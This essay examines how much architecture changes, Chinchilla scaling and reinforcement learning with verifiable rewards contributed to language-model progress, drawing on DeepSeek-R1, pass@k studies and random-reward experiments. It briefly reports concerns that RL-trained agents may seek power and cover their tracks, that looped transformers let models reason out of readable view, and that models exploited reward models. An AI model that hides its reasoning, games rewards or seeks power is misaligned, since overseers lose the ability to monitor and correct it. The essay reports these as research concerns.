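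Others now treat commercial usefulness as an aim of safety research. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Gleave argued that safety techniques should be good enough to give companies a competitive advantage, because several countries now have leading AI developers and everyone is only as safe as the least safe model. RLHF did give companies such an advantage, and its critics object to it for that reason.

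Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He is concerned partly because companies now use reinforcement learning to train AI agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to seek power and cover their tracks. In 2023 he had written that bringing forward a "ChatGPT-style wakeup" by a week did no major harm. With risks that high and that near, a week of preparation matters more than it seemed to then.

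## How much of the progress came from changes in architecture?

The common explanation of ChatGPT's gains is that a new architecture played no important part. Outsiders can't check this directly, because OpenAI has never described the network behind GPT-3.5. But researchers have measured how much the known changes to the transformer help, which gives a rough idea of how much a new design could have added between GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

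### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019. The largest version has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. GPT-3 has nearly the same design, but its largest version has 96 layers and over a hundred times as many parameters. The main difference in design is that every other attention layer in GPT-3 attends only to nearby tokens, which saves computation.

OpenAI has disclosed less about later models. Its technical report on GPT-4 describes a transformer-style model trained to predict the next token, but OpenAI withheld the size and the rest of the design, citing competition and safety. Press reports in 2023 described GPT-4 as a mixture of experts, but OpenAI did not confirm this.

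### What has changed inside the transformer

Developers have replaced several parts of the 2017 design. One is the activation function, a simple calculation inside each dense layer that lets the network do more than add up weighted inputs. GPT-2 and GPT-3 use GELU, while many newer models use SwiGLU, in which one part of the layer controls how much of another part's output gets through.

Normalization rescales the numbers passing through the network so that they don't grow or shrink out of control. The 2017 transformer did this after each layer. GPT-2 and GPT-3 do it before each layer, which makes deep networks easier to train. A newer version, RMSNorm, leaves out one step of the calculation.

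Attention alone does not account for word order, so a transformer also needs a positional encoding. The 2017 design added a fixed pattern of waves to the tokens, while GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned numbers for each position. Rotary encoding instead rotates the vectors that attention compares. The angle depends on each token's position, so the result of the comparison reflects how far apart two tokens are.

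A mixture of experts is a larger change. It replaces a dense layer with many separate networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The model can then have many more parameters without doing more arithmetic for each token.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured the first three kinds of change in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which they have since revised. They trained a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one part at a time with an older or different one, and calculated the compute-equivalent gain of each change at a fixed loss. Mixture of experts is hard to test at this size, so they relied on other studies for that figure.

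| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| GELU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Fixed waves to rotary encoding | 1.44 |
| Normalizing before each layer instead of after | 1.87 |
| Older normalization (LayerNorm) to RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Dense layers to mixture of experts | up to 2 (other studies) |

Gains measured one at a time exaggerate the total. Gundlach and colleagues replaced parts of a modern transformer with older ones, and multiplying the separate effects, including a small one from a training setting, gives 3.55. But when they put all the old parts back at once, the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the old one, or 2.7 times if one compares individual training runs instead of fitted trends. They compare this to a Model T engine, which might work worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it.

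These figures allow a rough estimate of how much architecture contributed to ChatGPT's gains. GPT-3 already included the largest of the small improvements, normalizing before each layer. If OpenAI made all the other changes in the table for GPT-3.5, and their gains multiply in full, the result would be equivalent to using about 3.7 times the compute. Within the GPT-3 family, 130 times the compute raised the HellaSwag score from 55 to 79 percent, so at the same rate 3.7 times the compute would add 6 or 7 points. GSM8K may respond to compute differently, but a gain of this size seems unlikely to explain most of the new base model's 48-point lead over davinci on that test. OpenAI could have had a much better unpublished design, though nothing it has disclosed suggests this.

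### The move from LSTMs to transformers

Gundlach and colleagues started from an earlier estimate of total progress. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed hundreds of language models and estimated that training a model to the same performance took about 1/22,000 as much compute with the methods of 2023 as with those of 2012.

In the small-scale experiments, the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold gain, even including the move from the LSTM (long short-term memory network) to its successor, the transformer. Adding other studies' estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens raised the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

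The explanation Gundlach and colleagues propose is that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. They trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes and fitted this curve to the best results of each:

loss − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

C is the training compute, A and α are constants for each kind of network, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model could avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers. Ten times the compute reduces the avoidable part of the loss by 14 percent for an LSTM and 19 percent for a transformer.

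Because of this small difference, if a transformer gets ten times the compute, an LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, times as much as before to match it. The transformer's advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its compute. On the fitted curves, the advantage was 7.9-fold at a high loss and 29-fold at a lower one. Extended to the compute budgets of 2017, when the transformer appeared, the curves give an advantage of about 77-fold, not far from Ho and colleagues' estimate of 60-fold.

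A likely reason is that an LSTM reads text one token at a time and has to fit everything it may need later into a fixed-size memory. A transformer can look back at each earlier token directly, so a larger model has more information to work with.

The gain from changes made since 2017 grew little with compute. Transformers with the old parts had a scaling exponent (α) of 0.089, close to the modern ones' 0.093, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the gap between them as constant. If the difference in exponents is real, the newer parts would be equivalent to about a 2-fold increase in compute by 2023, instead of 1.33-fold, which is still small compared with the gain from replacing LSTMs.

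If efficiency gains depend on scale, much of the apparent progress in algorithms may come from spending more to train existing designs. Gundlach and colleagues imagine developers training the same design, a modern transformer with mixture of experts, on ever larger budgets. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM would rise by about 63 percent a year, but it would stay at twice the efficiency of an ordinary transformer. In training runs of only 10^16 operations, all the progress in algorithms since 2012 might amount to about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law implies for a decade of better chips.

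### Balancing parameters and data

The second-largest gain Gundlach and colleagues found came from changing the balance between model size and training text, not from architecture. Pretraining compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to train on less text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to use most of any increase in compute to make models larger. With ten times the compute, developers would use about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the text.

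In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that when compute grows tenfold, model size and training data should each grow by roughly 3.2 times. People call this Chinchilla scaling, after the model they trained to demonstrate it. Earlier advice had put more of the added compute into model size. Later researchers traced that advice to the small size of the models tested, an incomplete count of their parameters and an unsuitable training setting.

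Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts the loss from the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D:

loss = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28 + 1.69

Gundlach and colleagues used it to calculate how much extra compute the 2020 advice would require. At 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, a developer who followed that advice would need 3.7 times as much compute as one who used the best balance. The waste would be greater at larger compute budgets.

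GPT-3's balance between parameters and training text was better than the advice implied. The formula gives a loss of 2.00 for its 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, and a better-balanced model could reach the same loss with about a third of the compute. OpenAI could therefore have gained about as much by training a smaller network on more text as by adopting all the later changes in the table. It's unclear whether OpenAI did so for GPT-3.5, which finished training at about the time DeepMind published its result.

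### Dividing up the gain

Extending the trends to the typical budget of 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012. The move from LSTMs to early transformers contributes a factor of 352, Chinchilla scaling a factor of 3.7, and the smaller changes a factor of 2.6.

These gains multiply, so ordinary percentages overstate each one's share. Without Chinchilla scaling, the total would fall from 3,360 to about 910, which suggests that it accounts for 73 percent. The same calculation gives 99.7 percent for the move to transformers and 62 percent for the smaller changes, and the shares add up to far more than 100 percent. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so shares based on them add up to 100 percent. Chinchilla scaling's share is log 3.7 / log 3,360, or 16 percent, in any base. In base 2, the logarithm of a gain is the number of times efficiency doubled.

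| Source of gain | Gain | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
| Smaller changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 11.7 | 100% |

Most of the last gain comes from the assumed factor of 2 for mixture of experts. The newer activation functions, normalization and positional encoding together contribute only 3 or 4 percent of the total.

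Architecture mattered enormously when transformers replaced LSTMs, and much less in the following six years. By these estimates, an LSTM would have needed hundreds of times the compute to match even an early transformer. ChatGPT's advantage over GPT-3 probably required no new architecture, since both are transformers, but that doesn't mean architecture matters little in general.

### How reliable are these estimates?

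The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, about 1/6,000 as many as GPT-3. Its training took roughly 2 × 10^17 operations, so the estimates for 2023 extend the trends to budgets about 65,000 times larger, and small errors in the exponents can change those estimates greatly. If the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents were 25 percent narrower or wider, the total gain could range from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed to match the measured loss at 10^16 operations. The two largest sources would still account for most of the gain, so the ranking of the sources is more reliable than the estimated sizes of their gains.

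The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage. Researchers have spent years finding good settings for large transformers but very little time on large LSTMs. In these experiments, the training procedure traced an LSTM's errors back through only 32 tokens, while a transformer could look back over as many as 128. But passages of 128 tokens are short, and the transformer's advantage might be larger on long documents.

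The total gain to be explained is itself uncertain. A later correction for bias in the historical data could lower Ho and colleagues' estimate about tenfold, to some 2,200, which is less than the 3,360 that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct. If the original estimate is right, a factor of 6.5 remains unexplained. Better data might account for some of that. Most of the older web datasets in one large comparison were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, but newer ones may be considerably better.

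Counting training operations also misses some effects of architecture. RMSNorm saves little compute, but it can make training more stable, and a design that is efficient at small sizes is useless if it fails at large ones. The study covers only pretraining methods available by 2023, so it can't be used to compare architecture with RLHF.

### Mixture of experts and cheaper attention

The best evidence that architecture has mattered more recently is how widely developers have adopted mixture of experts. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and MiniMax-M2 as current model families that use it. The gpt-oss models, whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025, also use it. The larger one has 117 billion parameters but uses only about 5 billion of them for each token.

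The twofold gain from mixture of experts in Gundlach and colleagues' total may be too low for these models. It comes from earlier studies, most of which found a gain of about two or less. Developers have since found better ways to increase the number of experts, and the benefit of these methods may grow with compute, as the transformer's did. With mixture of experts, a model of a given size also takes less compute to run, which a comparison of training compute doesn't measure.

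Some developers have changed the attention mechanism. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Linear attention instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, much as an LSTM does, so computation grows only in proportion to the length. Because a summary loses detail, hybrid models keep ordinary attention in some layers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, uses linear attention in three of every four layers. The main benefit is that long texts take less computation to process, which matters for products but may hardly affect pretraining loss.

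### Is GPT-6 Astra a looped transformer?

In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, or a looped transformer, in GPT-6 Astra. A looped transformer passes its intermediate results through the same block of layers more than once before it produces a token. The report alarmed some safety researchers because the model can do more of its reasoning without writing it in text that people can read.

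OpenAI's response came close to confirming the report. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) says that Pachocki and several colleagues replied that OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki promised to share more details of the architecture later. A week after the first report, *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) still referred to "architecture rumors".

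According to *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, Wallstreetcn's (华尔街见闻) Chinese version of Raschka's article, Pachocki said that the computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is less than twice as deep as in GPT-4, or not much shallower. Depth here means the number of steps that must happen one after another. This rules out dozens of passes through a large part of the network, but not two passes through half the network.

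Kahn writes that looped transformers can match standard ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power, but cites no study. *SMELT* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and elsewhere, has the best-controlled measurement and finds a far smaller saving. It notes that many earlier comparisons gave looped models extra compute. Running 12 layers twice takes about as much arithmetic as running 24 different layers once, although the looped model stores only half as many weights. Kahn's figure may reflect such savings in size.

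To avoid this problem, the researchers matched the arithmetic per token, the total number of parameters and the memory needed for long texts. In one example, they ran the middle 6 of 12 layers twice, so each token went through 18 layer steps. They then made the layers narrower to bring the arithmetic back down, and increased the number of experts per layer from 192 to 288 to restore the total number of parameters. Across models with up to 54 billion parameters, looping saved 6.8 to 18.0 percent of training compute. This is a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.07 to 1.22, similar to that of SwiGLU.

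Two results suggest that looping could help more than this. The saving grew with compute over the range tested, so it might be larger at the scale of GPT-6 Astra. The looped models also improved on benchmarks by more than expected from their lower loss.

Other experiments are less clear. Gao and colleagues trained a looped model with 20 billion parameters that overtook an ordinary one with 30 billion after about 600 billion tokens. But they matched the two on training time rather than on the amount of arithmetic. The looped model did about 1.4 times as much arithmetic per token, and it needed less memory, which let the chips work more efficiently. In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026), a looped model matched an ordinary one about twice its size on reasoning tests after the same training compute, but it did worse overall and needed more compute to answer.

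Looping may therefore help with reasoning more than with prediction in general. Raschka reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of logic puzzles, compared with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI changed much else between the two models, so measuring how much looping contributed would require a version of Astra without it.

The measured savings are also too small to explain much of the recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

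## Has later reinforcement learning given models new abilities?

In 2022, RLHF was a small final stage of training, and its rewards came from a model's prediction of what people would like. Developers have since turned to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards correct answers and usually involves far more training. If any kind of reinforcement learning gives language models abilities they didn't get from pretraining, RLVR is the most likely to. It is also easier to study than RLHF, because researchers can count correct answers.

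### A reward for correct answers

Lambert explains that RLVR replaces the reward model with a verification function, which usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer or working code and 0 for a failure. Because the reward depends only on the result, the model can write any reasoning before its answer, and training strengthens whatever reasoning tends to lead to a correct one.

Because a reward model makes errors, training against it stops helping after a point, as Stiennon and colleagues found with summaries. A direct check of whether the answer is correct is much harder to exploit. The Chinese company DeepSeek used no reward model for reasoning tasks when it trained the reasoning models described in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), because it had seen models learn to exploit reward models in large training runs.

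According to Lambert, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models to use RLVR successfully, and the rest of the industry soon followed. Models also began generating far more answers during reinforcement learning. InstructGPT generated 256,000, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, generated about 5.3 million, each up to 32,768 tokens long and later up to 65,536. In July 2025 xAI showed a chart suggesting that reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model had taken about as much compute as pretraining, compared with 1.6 percent as much for InstructGPT.

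### One step of training

DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, needs a value function to estimate how well each answer should do, and this extra network is usually about as large as the language model. GRPO replaces this network by having the model answer the same question several times and comparing each answer's score with the group's average.

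In each step of R1-Zero's training, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. An answer with reward r got this score:

score = (r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 4 of the 16 answers to a question are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong one scores −0.58. GRPO makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, with a limit on the size of each change, as in PPO.

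| Correct answers out of 16 | Score of each correct answer | Score of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

Training reinforces a correct answer most strongly when correct answers are rare. But if every answer is wrong, all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between special tags, but this reward cancels out when all 16 answers do so. RLVR can therefore only start from problems that the model already solves sometimes.

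DeepSeek also let the model move much further from its starting point than OpenAI had. It gave the KL penalty a twentieth of the weight OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Every 400 steps, it also replaced the penalty's reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero, so the penalty compared R1-Zero with its base model only for the first 400 steps.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

R1-Zero is the clearest public demonstration of what RLVR can do, because DeepSeek applied RLVR directly to a base model with no supervised fine-tuning. The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek used a short template instructing the model to reason first and then answer.

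On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, the model's average score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent over 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7 percent. The architecture and pretraining did not change, so reinforcement learning alone produced the 62-point gain in the average score.

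The model's reasoning also became longer, although length was not rewarded. The model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and during training it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often. By the end of training, it scored 95.9 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and 75.8 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

R1-Zero was a poor assistant, however. It mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and followed only 46.6 percent of the prompts in a test of precise instructions. DeepSeek added supervised examples and preference training to build R1.

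Guo and colleagues write that pretrained models have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning and that the key is to unlock it, so they don't describe the gain as entirely new ability. The pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages included many answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model could therefore already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. A rise in the average score doesn't show whether the model also learned to produce solutions that the base model couldn't.

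### Counting many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving the base model more chances. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. To estimate it for one problem, they sampled n answers, counted the c correct ones, and calculated:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

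C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the chance that k answers drawn at random are all wrong. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, there are 120 ways to choose 3 of the 10, and 56 of these contain only wrong answers. Pass@3 is then 1 − 56/120, or 53 percent, while pass@1 is 20 percent.

Whether the base model or the trained model scores higher can depend on how many attempts each is allowed. For example, a base model might solve problem A in 10 percent of attempts and problem B in 5 percent. After training, it might solve A in 90 percent of attempts and never solve B. Pass@1 would then rise from 7.5 to 45 percent, but pass@100 would fall from over 99 percent to 50 percent.

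Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. The next table shows a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family at several points in its training. Omni-MATH is the harder of the two problem sets.

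| | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Early in training, the differences at 256 attempts are about one point and go in both directions. The later decline on Omni-MATH is clearer. Training made the model less likely to solve some problems even once, presumably because it stopped using approaches that had seldom earned a reward. Making the trained model's output as random as the base model's recovered only part of the loss.

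The results on individual problems are similar. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those.

Some of the base model's correct answers could be lucky guesses, since an AIME answer is a whole number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning for the hardest problems, and judged that most of those the base model solved had at least one sound solution. Their standard was generous. One of the two solutions they print as correct uses a valid method but miscounts a total as 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The final answer is right partly by luck, because the two errors cancel. Guessing matters much less in programming, where the code has to pass every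 test.

The paper also describes one kind of training, distillation, that did extend what a model could solve. DeepSeek had fine-tuned a Qwen model on reasoning written by R1, and the resulting model beat its base model however many attempts each was given. Fine-tuning can evidently add new abilities when a stronger model writes the examples.

A smaller test gives similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When sampled 64 times on each problem, the base model solved all 29. It was right in 23.5 percent of single attempts, so it could already solve these problems some of the time.

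Developers now use the same idea to judge base models before any reinforcement learning. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model, uses pass@k with many attempts to measure performance on hard problems, because single answers vary widely and often contain formatting errors.

### Similar gains without training

If reinforcement learning mostly makes a base model's better answers more frequent, sampling from that model more cleverly might do the same. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*, using a method that favours whole answers to which the base model gives a high probability. It raises each answer's probability to the fourth power, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

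Karan and Du's method differs from lowering the temperature, a common way to make the software favour the most probable next token. Suppose an answer can begin with A, which leads to one continuation with a probability of 40 percent, or with B, which leads to two continuations with probabilities of 30 percent each. At a low temperature that raises each token's probability to the fourth power, the software would choose B about 84 percent of the time, because B is the more likely first token. Karan and Du's method applies the same power to the probabilities of whole answers, and would choose A 61 percent of the time, because A leads to the most likely whole answer. This helps when a likely first step leads to many mediocre solutions.

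Nobody can list every possible answer, so the method approximates the result. It writes 192 tokens, picks a random point in the text so far, and rewrites everything after it. It usually keeps the more probable version, and it never checks whether an answer is correct. After ten such rewrites, it adds another 192 tokens and repeats the process.

| Score on MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
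|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 49.8% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 62.8% |
| Base model, Karan and Du's method | 74.8% | 70.6% |
| After GRPO | 78.5% | 74.0% |

The new method achieved about 87 percent of GRPO's gain without changing the weights. It beat GRPO with both models on HumanEval's programming problems, although the GRPO versions had been trained only on mathematics.

Lowering the base model's temperature alone could produce over half of GRPO's gain on MATH-500. Yue and colleagues reported a base score of only 34.5 percent for Qwen2.5-7B on the same test, so the apparent gain from reinforcement learning ranges from 11 to 40 points, depending on how the base model is sampled and prompted. This is a reason to distrust large before-and-after gains in general.

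Karan and Du's sampling method generates about 8.8 times as many tokens per answer, so it takes much more compute to use. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute once, during training, and the trained model can then give good answers without much more. Karan and Du also compared their method with fairly small training runs, so we don't know whether sampling could match a run as long as R1-Zero's.

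### Gains from random rewards

In a 2025 study of "spurious" rewards, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, the model's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so they can't have taught the model to solve new problems.

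Meta's Llama and the open OLMo 2 models, however, improved little or got worse with random rewards. The gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

The review gives three competing explanations. Shao and colleagues attributed the gain to the limit on how much training can change each token's probability. If the limit is 1.2 times the old value, a token at 1 percent can rise only to 1.2 percent, but a token at 90 percent has a limit of 108 percent, which no probability can reach. Random updates would then tend to strengthen the model's existing habits. One of Qwen's habits was to reason in the style of computer code, which happened to work well.

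Others suspect memorization. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could fill in the rest of 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 percent of each, while Llama 3.1 8B could do so for 3.8 percent. Qwen had probably seen many of the test problems in pretraining. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers. A third group thinks that the limit has too little effect to matter and that strong models from other families can also improve.

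*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that the original experiment left out Qwen's usual instruction to put the final answer in a box, an omission that can greatly change the starting score. It finds that random rewards mainly affect how varied the model's output is. This fits Karan and Du's result that a lower temperature raised the same model's score on the same test by 19.4 points, almost as much as random rewards did.

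These findings weaken both sides' evidence, since so many experiments in this dispute used Qwen models and MATH-500. Yue and colleagues' evidence is weakened less than most because they also tested a Llama model and recent programming problems.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards as a measuring tool, applying reinforcement learning to copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining. The earliest copies barely improved, even with correct rewards. Later copies improved with correct rewards but not much with random ones. Among even later copies, some reached high accuracy with random rewards too. The same reinforcement learning can therefore look useless, instructive or unnecessary, depending on how much pretraining came before it.

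### The case for new abilities

Yue and colleagues' longest run in the table above was 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero, and they leave open whether much longer training could eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, short training mostly fixed the format of answers, but another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 percent even when the scoring ignored format. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that prolonged training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on strong baselines by 14.7 percent in mathematics, 13.9 percent in programming and 54.8 percent on logic puzzles. But these are average scores, so they can't show by themselves that the original model would have failed even with many attempts.

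*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts an ability as new only if it lets the model solve a problem that the base model could not solve with any number of attempts. Almost no training could meet this standard, because with unlimited attempts a language model would eventually write nearly any solution. Yue and colleagues recognize this, and stress that their base models succeeded within 128 to 1,024 attempts. But researchers have to choose such a limit, and their results can depend on which one they choose.

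The choice matters most for long tasks. A model that gets each step right 60 percent of the time finishes a ten-step problem in 0.6 percent of attempts, so it will probably succeed at least once in 256. It finishes a 30-step problem about once in 4.5 million attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 90 percent per step, it finishes the 30-step problem in 4 percent of attempts. Judged by pass@256, the same improvement only makes the model more reliable on the short problem but gives it a new ability on the long one.

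This also suggests how reinforcement learning could help a model solve problems that its base model never solves. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a question when all its answers are wrong. But practice on easier questions may make the steps reliable enough for it to succeed occasionally on harder ones, and training can then reinforce those successes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on problems in a suitable order can give a model abilities beyond those of its base in this way.

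*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of both sides, concludes that the effect depends on how close a task is to the limit of what the base model can do. Reinforcement learning makes the model succeed more often at tasks it can already do, and may produce new behaviour on tasks near that limit. This seems the best reading of the evidence so far, and it explains why experiments on school mathematics, which recent base models can mostly do, keep finding little new behaviour.

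### How much can a model learn from rewards?

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), by Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, compares how much information a model gets per token in pretraining and in RLVR. Ord estimates that each pretraining token provides up to 16 bits early on and about 3 bits for most of training. In RLVR, the model may write 10,000 tokens before it learns whether it succeeded, which is at most one bit. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 1/30,000 of the 3 bits from pretraining. For tasks that take a million tokens, pretraining provides millions of times as much information per token.

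A success-or-failure result carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds 5 percent of the time, the result carries about 0.29 bits on average, because failure is already expected.

Ord warns that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that it may learn less. A bit of information about whether a proof works may also be more useful than many bits about the wording of a hasty internet comment. Ord guesses that reinforcement learning produces deep but narrow skills, while pretraining improves a model at thousands of things at once.

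By this reckoning, R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers could have supplied at most 5.3 million bits about correctness, or roughly 0.7 megabytes. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens at 3 bits each would supply more than 5 terabytes, so the rewards can't account for much of R1-Zero's knowledge. But 0.7 megabytes is as much as the plain text of a long novel, enough to describe some new methods of reasoning, so reinforcement learning could still have taught the model some new skills.

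Ord's second argument is about scaling. *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* uses OpenAI's published results to estimate that using 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning brings the same gain as using 100 times as much compute to answer. Ord thinks most of the benefit of RLVR comes from letting models make good use of longer reasoning, in one case about 30 times longer. Users pay for that reasoning every time they ask a question.

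Commenters accepted that the effect was real but questioned its size and cause. One pointed out that if reinforcement learning were always 10,000 times less efficient than pretraining, this would delay its gains but not slow their growth. Growth slows only if efficiency falls during training, which happens when reasoning gets longer, because each answer takes more compute but still yields only one reward. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps. Ord agreed that the information argument could explain only part of the poor scaling. Another commenter argued that the comparison leaves out skills that no web text can teach, and that reinforcement learning may be worth using for these however inefficient it is.

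Whether making good use of longer reasoning counts as a new ability depends partly on how "new" is defined. Base models can already do some of it. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that longer worked solutions in the prompt generally improved base models' scores on MATH-500. This suggests that reinforcement learning developed a behavior that a good prompt can also encourage.

### New training for an old model

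Most of these experiments used base models from 2024 or later, pretrained on far more text than GPT-3. Lambert's lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models* says that, according to several sources, reinforcement learning for reasoning became practical only with models from about 2024, because it needed base models above a certain level of ability. A weaker model would rarely reach a correct answer, so it would rarely get a reward.

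In June 2026, Hugh Zhang applied modern post-training to GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. After supervised fine-tuning on examples of reasoning and then reinforcement learning, the model solved 24 percent of the GSM8K school mathematics problems, about as many as a fine-tuned GPT-3 with 12 billion parameters had solved.

The result shows that a 2019 architecture can do more mathematics than anyone got from it at the time, but reinforcement learning may not have supplied the ability. A newer model wrote the reasoning examples, and GPT-2 may have learned its methods from them, just as the distilled Qwen model did from R1's. The examples may also have made GPT-2 good enough to earn rewards often enough to learn from them, so the experiment doesn't contradict the idea that reinforcement learning needs a minimum level of ability to work. Nobody could have run the experiment in 2019 or 2020, because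 there was no better model to write the examples.

### What this implies about RLHF in 2022

R1-Zero's gains are not evidence that RLHF made ChatGPT better at reasoning. OpenAI's reward model for InstructGPT scored answers by how much contractors would like them, and nothing in the procedure checked whether a calculation was right. InstructGPT also generated about a twentieth as many answers during training as R1-Zero did, and they were far shorter.

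The sceptical results apply better to ChatGPT's fine-tuning, though only as indirect evidence. If RLVR mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, even though it rewards correctness directly and runs for much longer, RLHF is unlikely to have added much more in 2022. That supports the elicitation view. But the base models of 2022 were weaker, so more tasks lay near the edge of their competence, where reinforcement learning may add the most.

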